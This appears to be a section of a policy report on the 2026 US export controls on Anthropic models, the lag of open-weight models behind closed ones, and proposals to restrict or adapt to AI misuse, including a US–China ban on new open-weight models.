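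On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's letter telling Anthropic it no longer needed a licence. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but that also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming.

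The episode shows that a restriction can badly miss its target when the company enforcing it can't verify the fact the rule depends on. It also shows that a hosted model is much easier to control than a published one, since the government needed to send only one letter to take Fable 5 away from everyone. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent process for doing so. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also took a less formal approach that summer, when it asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

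### How long it takes open models to catch up

Keeping one company's model from the public achieves little once anyone can download an equally capable one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far these downloadable models lag behind closed ones by finding the first day that a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high as a given open-weight model on a general index of AI ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

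The lag depends on the date, because it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6–7 months in cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. The main recent estimates are:

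| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

The evidence conflicts on whether open-weight models are further behind closed ones in hacking than in other skills. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from about six months earlier in general ability and one from about four months earlier in cybersecurity. AISI found the same model four months behind on 70 short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on the long simulated attack, but it gives the second result less weight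 because it comes from fewer tests.

AISI also found that the cybersecurity lag had become shorter than the 6–10 months seen for most of 2025. The House committee argues that the United States can no longer assume a safe six-month lead. It cites an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

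All these figures start from the release of a closed model, and developers may have had equally capable models in private for some time before that. The figures were also collected under laws that allow publishing weights, so they don't show how long a ban would hold.

Once a capability is available, using it can quickly become cheaper. AISI compared Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later, on the hacking tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures exclude the cost of training, so they mainly show how little money a person needs to misuse a model that is already available. Hardware is also less of a barrier, as Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best AI systems from a year or less earlier.

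### Using the delay to build defences

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that these trends make some restrictions much more promising than others. A government can keep track of the most advanced AI by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters. But keeping terrorists from a fixed capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, gets harder every year, because the capability might need a world-class cluster at first and only a gaming computer a couple of years later.

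Toner asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin with a few enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

Toner therefore recommends treating the period between a capability's first appearance and its general availability as an "adaptation buffer". During that time, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could prepare by helping power companies and other vital services improve their cybersecurity, or by stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic. Keeping the newest models private for a while lengthens the buffer, as does better forecasting of dangerous capabilities. She supports both, but opposes trying to restrict access indefinitely.

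A buffer of four to seven months is very short for some of this work. A software company can find and fix many flaws in that time, but a hospital may need years to replace old equipment, and a new vaccine usually takes longer than a few months to develop and distribute. Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, especially if several new threats arrive at once. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

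### Resilience and its limits

Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further, arguing in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that relying on restriction is brittle. A single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat it and leave society badly prepared. Serious enforcement would also require licences for new models and limits on publishing weights, which they fear would lead to permanent government control over research. They would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them.

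Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from cybersecurity. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have searched software for flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because companies have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the earlier spread of the Internet was rougher, when teenagers could bring down major websites. They also admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today, and that the American government has done little to fix this.

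Recent events give some support to people who doubt that defenders can keep up. In September and October 2026, attackers breached several large South Korean financial institutions using a freely available hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to public reports that the House committee cites. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per release. Publishing a fix before distributing it used to be fairly safe because working out an attack from it took skill and time. Browser makers can respond by distributing fixes sooner, so resilience can address this problem, but only after somebody notices it.

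The strongest argument for restriction concerns weapons that can't be adequately defended against. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of nuclear weapons, which governments try to stop from spreading because nobody can reliably shoot them down and threatening to retaliate is dangerous. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply similar reasoning to AI in a strategy paper that Toner criticises. They want to keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. They think a defence that usually works isn't enough, because a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

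But a lack of defences doesn't make a restriction on AI models enforceable. Other things an attacker needs may be easier to control. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack also takes materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Anderljung and Hazell likewise think that screening orders for toxic chemicals probably matters more than restricting the AI model that designs them. These controls are more likely to hold because nobody can copy a chemical like a file. They don't help against hacking, which takes only a computer and an Internet connection.

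### Chinese models and Plan A

Republican chairs of two House committees released a report on Chinese open-weight models on November 20, 2026, after a seven-month investigation. They recommend banning these models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and developing American open-weight alternatives (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

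Even these limited bans would take work to enforce. A company can download a model, modify it, rename it and build it into another product without mentioning where it came from. Sales records don't help, because downloads are often free. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day, though Airbnb has paid their developers nothing. DoorDash has used 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing just one of them could take six months.

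Federal contractors would probably comply with such a ban because they have valuable contracts to lose, but a criminal hacker has no such reason to stop using GLM-5.3. The proposal would therefore reduce American dependence on Chinese technology, which is the committees' main concern, without doing much about misuse.

Plan A, the proposed agreement between the United States and China, would stop companies from training new open-weight models but would not search for copies of existing ones. Congress made a similar choice in 1994 when it banned new assault weapons and let owners keep the ones they had. Searching for existing models would mean inspecting private computers worldwide, and anyone with a single missed copy could start distributing it again.

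Unlike guns, files don't wear out, so the old models would remain available indefinitely. Toner warns that new techniques could suddenly make them much better at hacking. But closed models would keep improving while the best open-weight model stayed the same. If the ban had begun in December 2026, when open-weight models were about three months behind, the lag would have grown to about 27 months two years later. Defenders would have much longer to prepare for each new capability.

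China would have to take part. An American ban alone would remove models like Amazon's Ergo but leave the better Kimi K3.1 Pro available, so the lag wouldn't change.

The ban would also become harder to enforce as training became cheaper. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $11 million after two years, $1.2 million after four and $140,000 after six, even if chips did not get cheaper. Very few organisations can spend $100 million on a model and then give it away, but many people could find $140,000. Thieves could also defeat the ban by stealing the weights of a closed model and publishing them.
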